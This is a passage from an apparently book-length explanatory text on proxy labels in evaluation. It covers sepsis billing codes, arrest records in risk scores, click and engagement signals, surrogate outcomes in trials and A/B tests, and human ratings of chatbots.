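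Health systems want to enroll the patients who will benefit most, and even with the new label they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. But some very sick people may gain little from extra appointments, while others with fewer conditions may gain a lot. Neither cost nor a count of conditions measures that benefit directly.

### Billing codes as labels for disease

A diagnosis code is closer to its target than cost is, because it at least names the disease. But hospitals' coding habits can change faster than the disease does. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) compares codes for severe sepsis and septic shock with clinical criteria that a computer can apply to electronic records. The criteria require a blood culture, a sustained course of antibiotics and signs of organ dysfunction. The study tracks trends under both methods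 across 7.8 million hospital stays between 2009 and 2014, and doctors reviewed 510 charts to check both.

| | Sepsis codes | Clinical criteria |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annual change in incidence | +10.3% | +0.6% |
| Annual change in hospital mortality | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Annual change in death or discharge to hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% |
| Sensitivity against chart review | 32.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of flagged cases that reviewers confirmed | 75.2% | 70.4% |

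Measured by billing codes, sepsis became about 63% more common in five years and much less deadly. Measured by clinical criteria, neither its incidence nor the combined rate of death and discharge to hospice changed significantly. The most likely explanation is that hospitals got better at recognising and coding sepsis, including milder cases. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with a sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. Coding more of the milder cases raises the apparent incidence and lowers the apparent mortality, because those cases are seldom fatal.

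This pattern can make a sepsis model appear to save lives. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. The study identified patients by billing codes. If the alerts and the campaign around them led staff to code milder cases as sepsis, mortality among coded patients would have fallen even if the alerts had helped nobody.

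Codes can also understate growth. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that sepsis incidence rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018 according to clinical data but fell by 4.0% a year according to explicit sepsis codes. Codes seem to undercount cases more consistently than they exaggerate growth. In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, chart review found sepsis in 4.1% of hospitalized patients in 2019, while two ways of using codes gave 1.0% and 1.4%.

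#### How the Epic sepsis model fared

The label for the first version of Epic's model relied on billing codes. According to the University of Michigan, Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and it was least useful for the cases they missed. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, which helps explain why their area under the curve of 0.63 was so far below Epic's own figures. Only 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis at any later point in their stay.

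Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of the model's accuracy came from clinicians' own actions. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which predictions counted:

- With all predictions up to discharge, the area under the curve was 0.87.
- With predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62.
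- With predictions from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

In 85% of stays with sepsis, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment. This is a form of label leakage, in which the inputs reveal the label. Predictions made early in a stay also use less data, which may explain some of the drop.

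Tuttle and colleagues note that outside evaluations of this version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure is the one from before clinicians acted, and Dutta and colleagues trace the highest to a study that used diagnosis codes as its label. The studies took place in different hospitals, so the label may not explain the whole range, but the most favourable result came from a study whose label was much like Epic's.

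Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version did better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The new version's range fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis. In one such analysis, Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

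The improvement cannot be attributed to the better label alone, because Epic also changed the type of model and had each health system train it on local data. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not meet the criteria. By Epic's count, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

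The clinical label is also flawed because it counts a patient as having sepsis only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the model raises an alert for a septic patient whom no clinician treats, the evaluation records a false alarm, even though an alert could have helped most in that case. The alerts may also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which makes the label positive and causes the evaluation to count the alert as correct. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect that both versions share.

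### Arrest as a label for offending

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether to detain or release the defendant until the case is over. Many courts give judges a risk score to help. The score is meant to predict whether the defendant would commit another offence, but developers train and test it on later arrests or convictions.

Arrests depend on policing as well as behaviour. If police catch half the offences in one neighbourhood and a fifth of those in another, people who offend equally often will have two and a half times as many arrests in the first. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites two studies that measured such differences using other data on the offences. One used surveys and direct observation to estimate who delivered drugs in Seattle, and found that concentrating police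 in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. The other used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how often drivers were speeding, and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after accounting for speeding.

Evaluating a risk score against re-arrest has the same problem as evaluating the health algorithm against cost. A score that assigns higher risk to residents of heavily policed areas will match the arrest data well, because police will arrest more of them. Evaluators cannot tell from this match whether those residents commit more offences.

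#### Why more predictors can make a model worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model more variables can worsen its predictions when the label is a biased proxy. Developers often include every variable they have, expecting the useful ones to improve predictions and training to ignore the rest. In the paper's example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose that where people live has little effect on whether they offend. The person in the heavily policed area has then probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, and is less likely than the other to offend in future. But a model trained on arrests learns that people from that area are more likely to be arrested again, so it raises this person's risk score when it should lower it. The model would predict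 offending better without the neighbourhood variable.

The general result compares two models that both predict the proxy as well as their inputs allow. One uses a set of predictors X, and the other uses X and an extra predictor Z. Their mean squared errors, measured against the target, differ as follows:

error with Z − error without Z = V − 2C

Here V is the additional variance in the proxy that Z explains, which cannot be negative. C is the average covariance between the larger model's prediction and the target among people with the same X. If C is zero or negative, and Z changes the predictions at all, adding Z makes the model worse on the target.

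The condition is easier to check when the prediction changes in proportion to Z. Developers should then leave Z out if, among people who are alike on the other predictors, it correlates with the proxy and the target in opposite directions, or does not correlate with the target at all. In the example, among people with equal arrest records, those in more heavily policed neighbourhoods tend to have more future arrests but commit fewer future offences.

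This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that, with X held fixed, a one-unit increase in Z goes with an increase of c in the proxy and b in the target. V − 2C is then proportional to c² − 2bc, so for a positive c, Z makes the model worse whenever b is less than half of c, even if b is positive. For example, if living in a certain area adds 10 percentage points to the predicted risk but only 3 to the real risk, including area as a predictor makes the predicted gap between areas wrong by 7 points, while omitting it makes the gap wrong by 3. If living there adds 7 points to the real risk, including area improves the model.

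None of this applies if the proxy differs from the target only by independent random noise, because b then equals c and extra predictors help. The result is a reason to be careful with predictors that affect how events get recorded, such as location, past spending or access to a doctor.

A developer can estimate c from the data but cannot estimate b without labels for the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with real arrest records and simulated future offences for 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They varied the assumed relationship between arrest in a heavily policed area and future offending among people with the same age and number of past arrests. A model that included the area predicted the simulated offences worse than one without it when the relationship was negative, and better when it was sufficiently positive. Whether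 to include the area therefore depends on this relationship, but a court could not learn the true relationship from the simulation.

Their second test had labels for health. They trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the care-management data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. The larger model had 150 predictors. The smaller one had 128, all about current health, and left out past costs and demographic variables. The team then counted how many patients each model selected who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. So a developer who can obtain only cost labels for training may still reduce the harm by choosing predictors related to health. The result is limited to this dataset and these groups of predictors, and does not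 show that dropping demographic variables helps in general.

### When outcomes exist only for some people

Outcome records can also be missing entirely for some people, a problem called selective labels. For example, when a judge detains a defendant, there is no record of what the defendant would have done if released. These gaps can leave an evaluator with very little idea of the outcome's true rate.

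Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants and police re-arrest 120 of those released, a rate of 20%. If judges had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 400 were re-arrested, to 52%, if all of them were. Testing a risk score on the 600 doesn't directly measure its accuracy for the 400, who include many of the people a new score might lead judges to treat differently.

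Adjusting for the recorded facts may not close this gap. Judges see things that aren't in the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court or whether relatives come to support them. If these impressions help judges predict risk at all, released defendants are safer than detained defendants with identical records, and a model trained on the released group will underestimate the risk of the detained group. If the impressions are wrong or prejudiced, the error might be smaller, or the model might overestimate that risk. The data alone are not enough to determine which is the case.

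The decision to order a test has the same role in medicine. Like the team at the Scottish hospital, Rhee and colleagues treated missing results as normal, on the grounds that doctors had probably seen no reason to order the test. This is a sensible guess for most patients, but it makes the number of negative labels depend on how often doctors test.

US hospitals were ordering more lactate tests each year, so Rhee and colleagues left lactate out of their main analysis of sepsis trends. The sepsis rate was flat in that analysis, but it rose 3.5% a year when they counted a high lactate level as a sign of organ dysfunction. More testing had probably turned up milder cases that would have been recorded as negative in earlier years. A model evaluated over the same years could seem to miss more cases, or to raise fewer false alarms, only because doctors were testing more patients.

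To fill such gaps, evaluators need outcomes for people the usual process would miss. A hospital could test a random sample of patients whom nobody suspects of having the disease. This is much harder for a court, because releasing defendants at random to learn what they do would put the public at risk.

### The case for keeping administrative labels

Sometimes the record is close to the target. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to predict spending, so cost is the right label. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice even for the care programme, because one of its aims was to reduce spending. The problem came from also using cost to decide who was sick.

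Administrative labels also make it possible to run evaluations that are too large for careful review. Doctors could not read 7.8 million charts, and the 510 they did read gave a wide 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity of sepsis codes, from 24% to 43%. Codes are useful for finding a group of patients who mostly had sepsis, since reviewers confirmed three-quarters of the cases with a sepsis code, a slightly higher share than for the clinical criteria. They are much worse for counting cases or for testing whether a model misses any.

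The more careful label may also be uncertain. Sepsis, for example, has competing definitions. A consistent but imperfect rule can be more useful for tracking a trend than expert judgements that vary between hospitals.

Rejecting a proxy does not remove its bias from the decision. If a hospital stops using a score, doctors still have to choose patients, and in the care programme their choices had barely changed the racial mix that the scores produced. Whether to drop a flawed score depends on how it compares with whatever would replace it, and an evaluator needs some measure of the target to compare them.

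These arguments are strongest when no better label can be collected, which developers should check. In the care programme, the hospital's databases already contained diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which were better labels. Offending is harder to measure because much of it is missing from official records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend obtaining the true label for a small sample where possible, even one too small for training, and using it to decide which predictors to include. Where that is impossible, they suggest simulating the target under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the choice of model changes. A court that did this might find that its preferred risk score depends on an untested assumption about policing.

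## Clicks and early outcomes as stand-ins for user benefit

Websites and apps record almost everything their users do, so their records have fewer gaps than those of hospitals or courts, but they are hard to interpret. A click shows that a user saw an item and found it attractive enough to open, but not whether they were glad they opened it.

Developers still train and evaluate search engines and recommender systems on clicks, viewing time and other signs of engagement because the outcomes they care about are harder to observe or take months to arrive. Netflix's recommender, for example, optimises for plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for whether members keep subscribing, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). For many social media companies, engagement is also closely tied to revenue. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social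 Media* (2025) points out that they earn most of their money from advertising, which depends on users viewing and clicking on ads.

### How position affects clicks

Users look at the top of a list more often than the bottom, so an item's position affects how many clicks it gets. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) sets out the usual model, in which users click on an item if they examine it and judge it relevant:

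probability of a click = probability of examination × relevance

Relevance here is the probability that a user who examines the item finds it worth clicking. The table applies the model to two items.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relevance | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of users who examine its position | 90% | 30% |
| Click rate | 27% | 15% |
| Click rate divided by examination probability | 0.3 | 0.5 |

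Item A gets nearly twice as many clicks as item B, although B is more relevant. In this model, nobody clicks on an irrelevant item, so a click has a specificity of 1. Its sensitivity is the probability that a user examines the item, which differs between positions. Because of this differential error, ranking the items by clicks puts A above B.

Dividing by the examination probability restores the order. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) built this correction into a training method. The method weights each click by the inverse of the probability that users examine its position, so a click on item B counts as 3.3 clicks and a click on item A as 1.1. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) explains that if the model of clicks is right and the probabilities are known, a ranking system trained on enough of these weighted clicks ends up the same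 as one trained on true relevance labels.

The probability that users examine each position is hard to estimate from ordinary logs, because the ranking system is designed to put relevant items at the top. Suppose users examine the first position 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time, and the items there have an average relevance of 0.5 and 0.25. The click rates are then 45% and 15%. An analyst who attributes the whole difference to position will conclude that users examine the first position three times as often as the second, when the true ratio is 1.5. Correcting for position with that estimate will give too much credit to items lower down. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) proposes a statistical adjustment for this problem. A company could also show items in random positions, but some users would get worse results.

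Dividing clicks by the probability that users examine an item cannot help with items they never see, because that probability is zero. It also works poorly for items they rarely see. If users examine a position 1% of the time, each click there counts as 100. An item with a relevance of 0.5 would get about five clicks from 1,000 appearances, give or take two, so its estimated relevance could easily be 0.3 or 0.7.

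Users may also click on a top result because they trust the search engine, even when the result looks unpromising. If 40% of users who examine an irrelevant top result click on it anyway, item A's click rate rises to 52.2%. Dividing by 0.9 then gives 0.58, which again puts item A ahead of item B. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) recommends an affine correction, which subtracts a constant before dividing. This is the same calculation as inverting the equation for an imperfect checker. A click in the top position now has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.36, so J is 0.54, and (0.522 − 0.36) / 0.54 gives the true relevance of 0.3.

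### Engagement and what users say they want

Even when perfectly corrected for position, clicks only show how attractive an item is to the people who look at it, and a misleading headline can be very attractive. Researchers can find out whether users value what they engage with by asking them.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users of Twitter, now called X, about the tweets its ranking algorithm chose for them. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw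 both sets in a random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---:|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
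| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. For political tweets, however, the algorithm did worse than showing the latest ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. An evaluator with only that figure would not have noticed the problem with political tweets.

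The study captured a single point in time, and its paid participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence. Its past recommendations affected which accounts people followed, and people may have learned to post the kind of tweets it promotes.

Later field experiments have tested alternatives to ranking by engagement. Northwestern University (2026) describes one that compared three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in chronological order, and one that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts and more to constructive dialogue. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

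Engagement and stated satisfaction can also rise together. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), a short-video platform trained its recommender partly on satisfaction questionnaires and tested it for seven days on 5.1% of its main traffic. Satisfaction, viewing time and seven-day retention all improved. But a week is too short to show whether users stayed satisfied, and training on questionnaires should itself improve questionnaire results.

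#### Stated preferences are proxies too

A defender of clicks could reply that surveys also have errors. Users can say they want to read more serious news without spending the time it takes to open an article. They may give answers that reflect well on them, or predict their own reactions badly. Few users answer surveys, and those who do may differ from the rest, so survey answers are another case of selective labels. So are the thumbs-up ratings that developers use to train chatbots. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, lists the quantity and quality of data among the main obstacles to using signals other than engagement.

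What people say they want may also not be good for them or for others. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of about twenty collected. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The small pool of tweets may have included few civil ones from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

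Retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, avoids some problems with clicks and surveys. It can be measured for every user, and users have longer to notice that a service is wasting their time. But people also return out of habit, or because their friends use the service. None of these measures is a gold label for benefit, but their errors have different causes, so an evaluator can use disagreements between them to decide where to look more closely.

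### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

Retention also takes a long time to observe. Companies usually evaluate changes with A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign users to different versions of a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Tests typically last three days to three months, while companies track their main goals quarterly or annually. Large platforms run tens of thousands of tests a year, so they cannot wait for each test's final outcome and rely on surrogates, early outcomes that stand in for later ones.

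Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial would have to run for years to measure survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment must give no further information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

If test scores are a valid surrogate for the effect of smaller classes on earnings, for example, pupils with the same scores must have the same distribution of later earnings whether their classes were small or large. This condition fails if smaller classes also improve social skills that raise earnings but do not show up in the scores.

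The criterion can fail even if the treatment has no such separate effect. Suppose half of an app's users are keen and half are casual. Keen users open the app daily and 90% of them stay for a year, while casual users open it weekly and 50% stay. The company then sends notifications that make casual users open the app daily but do not affect whether they stay. Everyone is now a daily user, and 70% of them stay, the same share of all users as before. A company that applied the old 90% figure for daily users would predict a gain of 20 percentage points in retention, when the true gain is zero. Keenness is a confounder because it affects both visits and retention. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects.

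#### The surrogate index

A single early outcome rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a prediction of the later outcome. Their method uses two datasets. The experiment records who received the treatment and their early outcomes, but not the later outcome. A separate historical dataset records early and later outcomes, but not the treatment. The method has three steps:

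1. Fit a model to the historical data that predicts the later outcome from the early outcomes and people's background characteristics.
2. Use this model to predict the later outcome of each person in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

In a linear model, the estimated effect on the long-term outcome is found by multiplying the treatment's effect on each early outcome by that outcome's weight in the prediction, then adding the results. Suppose each extra point in mathematics raises the predicted graduation rate by 1.5 percentage points, and each extra point in reading raises it by 1. If smaller classes add two points in mathematics and one in reading, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 percentage points.

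The estimate is valid under three assumptions. The treatment must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for background characteristics. The early outcomes must jointly meet the Prentice criterion. People with the same early outcomes and background characteristics must have the same distribution of later outcomes in both datasets, an assumption called comparability.

Using more early outcomes makes the Prentice criterion more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser whose historical data come from informative ads, where people who click are more likely to buy. If the advertiser evaluates a clickbait ad by clicks alone, the index will predict sales that never happen. Including time spent on the website would reduce the error, because visitors who feel misled tend to leave quickly.

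#### A test with nine years of data

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues for Independence, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to estimate this figure from Riverside's early outcomes alone. For the historical data, they used records of 13,725 people from three other parts of California and ignored who had been in the programme.

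The table compares the surrogate index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last for all nine years.

| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The naive estimate was much too high for years because the programme's effect faded. The index came close to the true figure after six quarters. It needed several quarters of data because the first captured little of the programme's effect. Among people with the same first-quarter outcomes, those in the programme still had an employment rate 5.2 points higher over the nine years. Among people with the same outcomes over six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points and not statistically significant.

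The comparability assumption held less well. Employment in Riverside was a statistically significant 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with the same background and the same outcomes in the first six quarters. A constant gap like this cancels when the control group's average is subtracted, which may be why the estimate was still accurate.

An evaluator using the index in practice could not run these checks, because no dataset would contain both the treatment and the later outcome. Without the Prentice criterion, the six-quarter data fit any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. So even the sign of the estimated effect depends on the assumptions. The researchers also knew the right answer when they concluded that six quarters were enough. They recommend building a library of surrogates that have worked in past studies, so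 that evaluators of a new programme can choose one in advance.

Some evidence suggests that the method works for businesses. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which customers to target, then compared the results with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing customers by their short-term revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. Choosing them by the index gave similar results to using the true long-term outcome, but the paper notes that this comparison had little statistical power.

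### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still worsen the outcome, even when people with better surrogate values generally have better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It would occur in the app example if the notifications also annoyed 5% of users into leaving. Visits would rise and the company would predict a 20-point gain in retention, but retention would fall by 5 points.

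The best-known case comes from heart medicine. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 75% of the 2,309 patients recruited by then had their extra beats suppressed by one of three drugs. The researchers randomly assigned only these patients to either the drug that had suppressed their extra beats or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 7.7% of patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 3.0% of those assigned to matching placebos. The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

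Every patient in the comparison had responded well by the surrogate measure, the count of extra beats. Extra beats did predict death among untreated patients, but the drugs also harmed the heart in some way that the count did not capture. This result applies to a particular group of patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended it to people with other heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

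Less dramatic errors are more common. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* describes the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which regulators approved because it lowered blood sugar. Later trials found that the drug did not reduce cardiovascular risk and that patients taking it had more hospital stays for heart failure. The paper also cites evidence that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimate health benefits by more than 40%.

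#### How often early results reverse online

The workshop participants largely agreed that reversals are rare on online platforms, and that published work exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find a single experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But Sigerson and colleagues list several reversals, including these:

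| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook removed quality controls, including those against clickbait, for some users | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less viewing after three weeks | More viewing after three months |

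All three changes affected the quality of what users saw. People respond immediately to a tempting headline or notification, but may take months to decide that a service is not worth their time. Early engagement is therefore least reliable for changes where the difference between attraction and benefit matters most. Participants also saw reversals in pricing experiments and in games that drive players away by charging them too aggressively.

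The evidence that reversals are rare has gaps. Companies run few long experiments and tend to stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad, so the tests that run long are not typical. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

Early outcomes can usually agree with long-term results and still miss real improvements. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 versions of Netflix's product from 200 A/B tests, using each metric's first 14 days to predict its value at day 63. The statistical conclusions matched those from the day-63 results about 95% of the time, but agreement can be high because most versions have no clear effect. Among tests with a significant improvement at day 63, the early data identified only 79% by one count and 65% by another.

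### Choosing a metric from past experiments

Companies with many completed experiments can check which early metrics predicted later results. They often call the long-term goal the north star metric. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed a method at Google that scores a proxy by how closely its measured effect in a new experiment should track the true effect on the north star:

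quality = alignment / √(1 + noise / signal)

Alignment is the correlation across experiments between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the north star. Signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments, and noise is the variance of the random error in measuring those effects. A good proxy must be aligned with the north star and respond to experiments clearly enough to measure despite the noise.

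The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has an alignment of 0.9 and a noise-to-signal variance ratio of 8, while proxy B has an alignment of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.56. Their quality scores are 0.30 and 0.40, so B is better. With ten times as many users, the noise variance falls by a factor of ten, the scores rise to 0.67 and 0.49, and A is better.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this on 307 A/B tests of a recommender system, using three early metrics chosen by experts. The metric that agreed best with the north star showed a significant effect in only 6% of tests, while the most sensitive metric showed one in 37% but agreed with the north star much less. A mixture whose weights depended on the size of each test had a quality score of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric and 0.28 for an earlier mixing method. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North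 Star* (2026) adds the north star to the mixture, since very large experiments may be able to measure it directly.

#### Why correlations across users mislead

A correlation between early behaviour and which users stay compares different people, but an evaluator needs to know how a product change affects the same people. Users who click a lot are usually more interested in a service, so they are also more likely to buy or subscribe. Yet a change that makes headlines more misleading can increase clicks and reduce purchases. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that clicks and purchases can be positively correlated across users even when the effects of product changes on them are negatively correlated.

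An analyst can instead compare effects across past experiments, but the correlation between users can still distort the results. Random assignment will sometimes put slightly more keen users in the treatment group. That group will then have more clicks and better retention by chance, even if the change did nothing. Over many experiments, these accidents make clicks and retention appear to move together. For experiments with n users each, split equally between treatment and control, Bibaut and colleagues show that on average

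covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance across users

Suppose the true effects have a covariance of −1, in arbitrary units, and the last term is +4. The measured covariance is then +3, so the proxy appears to move with the goal when it actually moves in the opposite direction. Adding more experiments of the same size would not remove this bias. With ten times as many users in each experiment, the last term falls to 0.4 and the measured covariance is −0.6, which at least has the right sign.

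Chance differences between the groups in an experiment can create a false correlation between its measured effects on a short-term metric and on a long-term one. Bibaut and colleagues found this error in Netflix's data when they plotted the two effects for 96 comparisons. The slope was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million. They used ordinary user data to estimate how much of the covariance between the effects came from chance, then subtracted it, which reduced the median error in the covariance by about 63%. Another solution is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then measure the effect on the short-term metric in one half and on the long-term metric in the other. The chance differences in the two halves are independent, so they no longer create a false correlation.

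In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix researchers used 123 past tests to compare a new proxy metric with the company's existing one. Netflix adopted the new metric and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

Many companies haven't run enough long experiments to fit a surrogate index's weights from experiments alone, which requires at least as many experiments as there are early metrics, and usually far more for a precise answer. They can instead fit the index to ordinary user data, but this risks confounding. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music streaming service, in which several methods based on such data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. Workshop participants often preferred to use the early value of the long-term metric itself, such as activity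 in the first week to predict activity after six months. They found this simpler method hard to improve on, and easier to explain to managers than a complicated index. It works less well for rare events such as travel bookings.

All these methods select proxies that predict retention, revenue or some other business goal. If that goal is a poor measure of benefit to users, these methods cannot correct for it.

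A metric that worked for one type of change may also fail for another. One workshop participant gave the example of a company whose users' activity on day 7 predicts their activity on day 60. If the company then sends users a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60 in the same way.

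## Human ratings as labels

Evaluators can ask people for ratings instead of guessing from clicks or return visits whether users were satisfied. People compare chatbots' answers, score translations and grade business advice, and researchers often treat these ratings as gold labels. But a rating depends on who gives it, what they see, how long they spend and what instructions they get.

The table compares three procedures. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the 2020 results of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where the public compares chatbots. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a set of 413 management questions, also called EuroExec.

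| | WMT 2020, Chinese to English | Compar:IA | EuroExec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 crowd workers | Members of the public | 47 business experts |
| What they see | A translation and a human reference translation | Two anonymous answers to their own question | Anonymous answers in shuffled order |
| What they do | Give a score from 0 to 100 | Pick the better answer or declare a tie | Score five qualities, complete a checklist and rank the answers |
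| Result | Average score | Ratings fitted to wins and losses | Share of questions solved, from two experts' grades |

Grading six answers to one EuroExec question took about five hours, and the whole project took more than 4,000 hours. By contrast, a visitor to Compar:IA can vote after only glancing at the answers.

Chatbot leaderboards usually turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength R and assumes that

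odds that A beats B = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 means ten wins for every loss. The ratings are purely relative, so they would be the same if every answer were equally worse. Some sites let voters reject both answers, but the ratings may not reflect this. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) has buttons for "both good" and "both bad", and the calculation counts both as ties.

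### What a majority vote can fix

Evaluators often collect several ratings of each item because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If three raters each judge 80% of answers correctly and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%.

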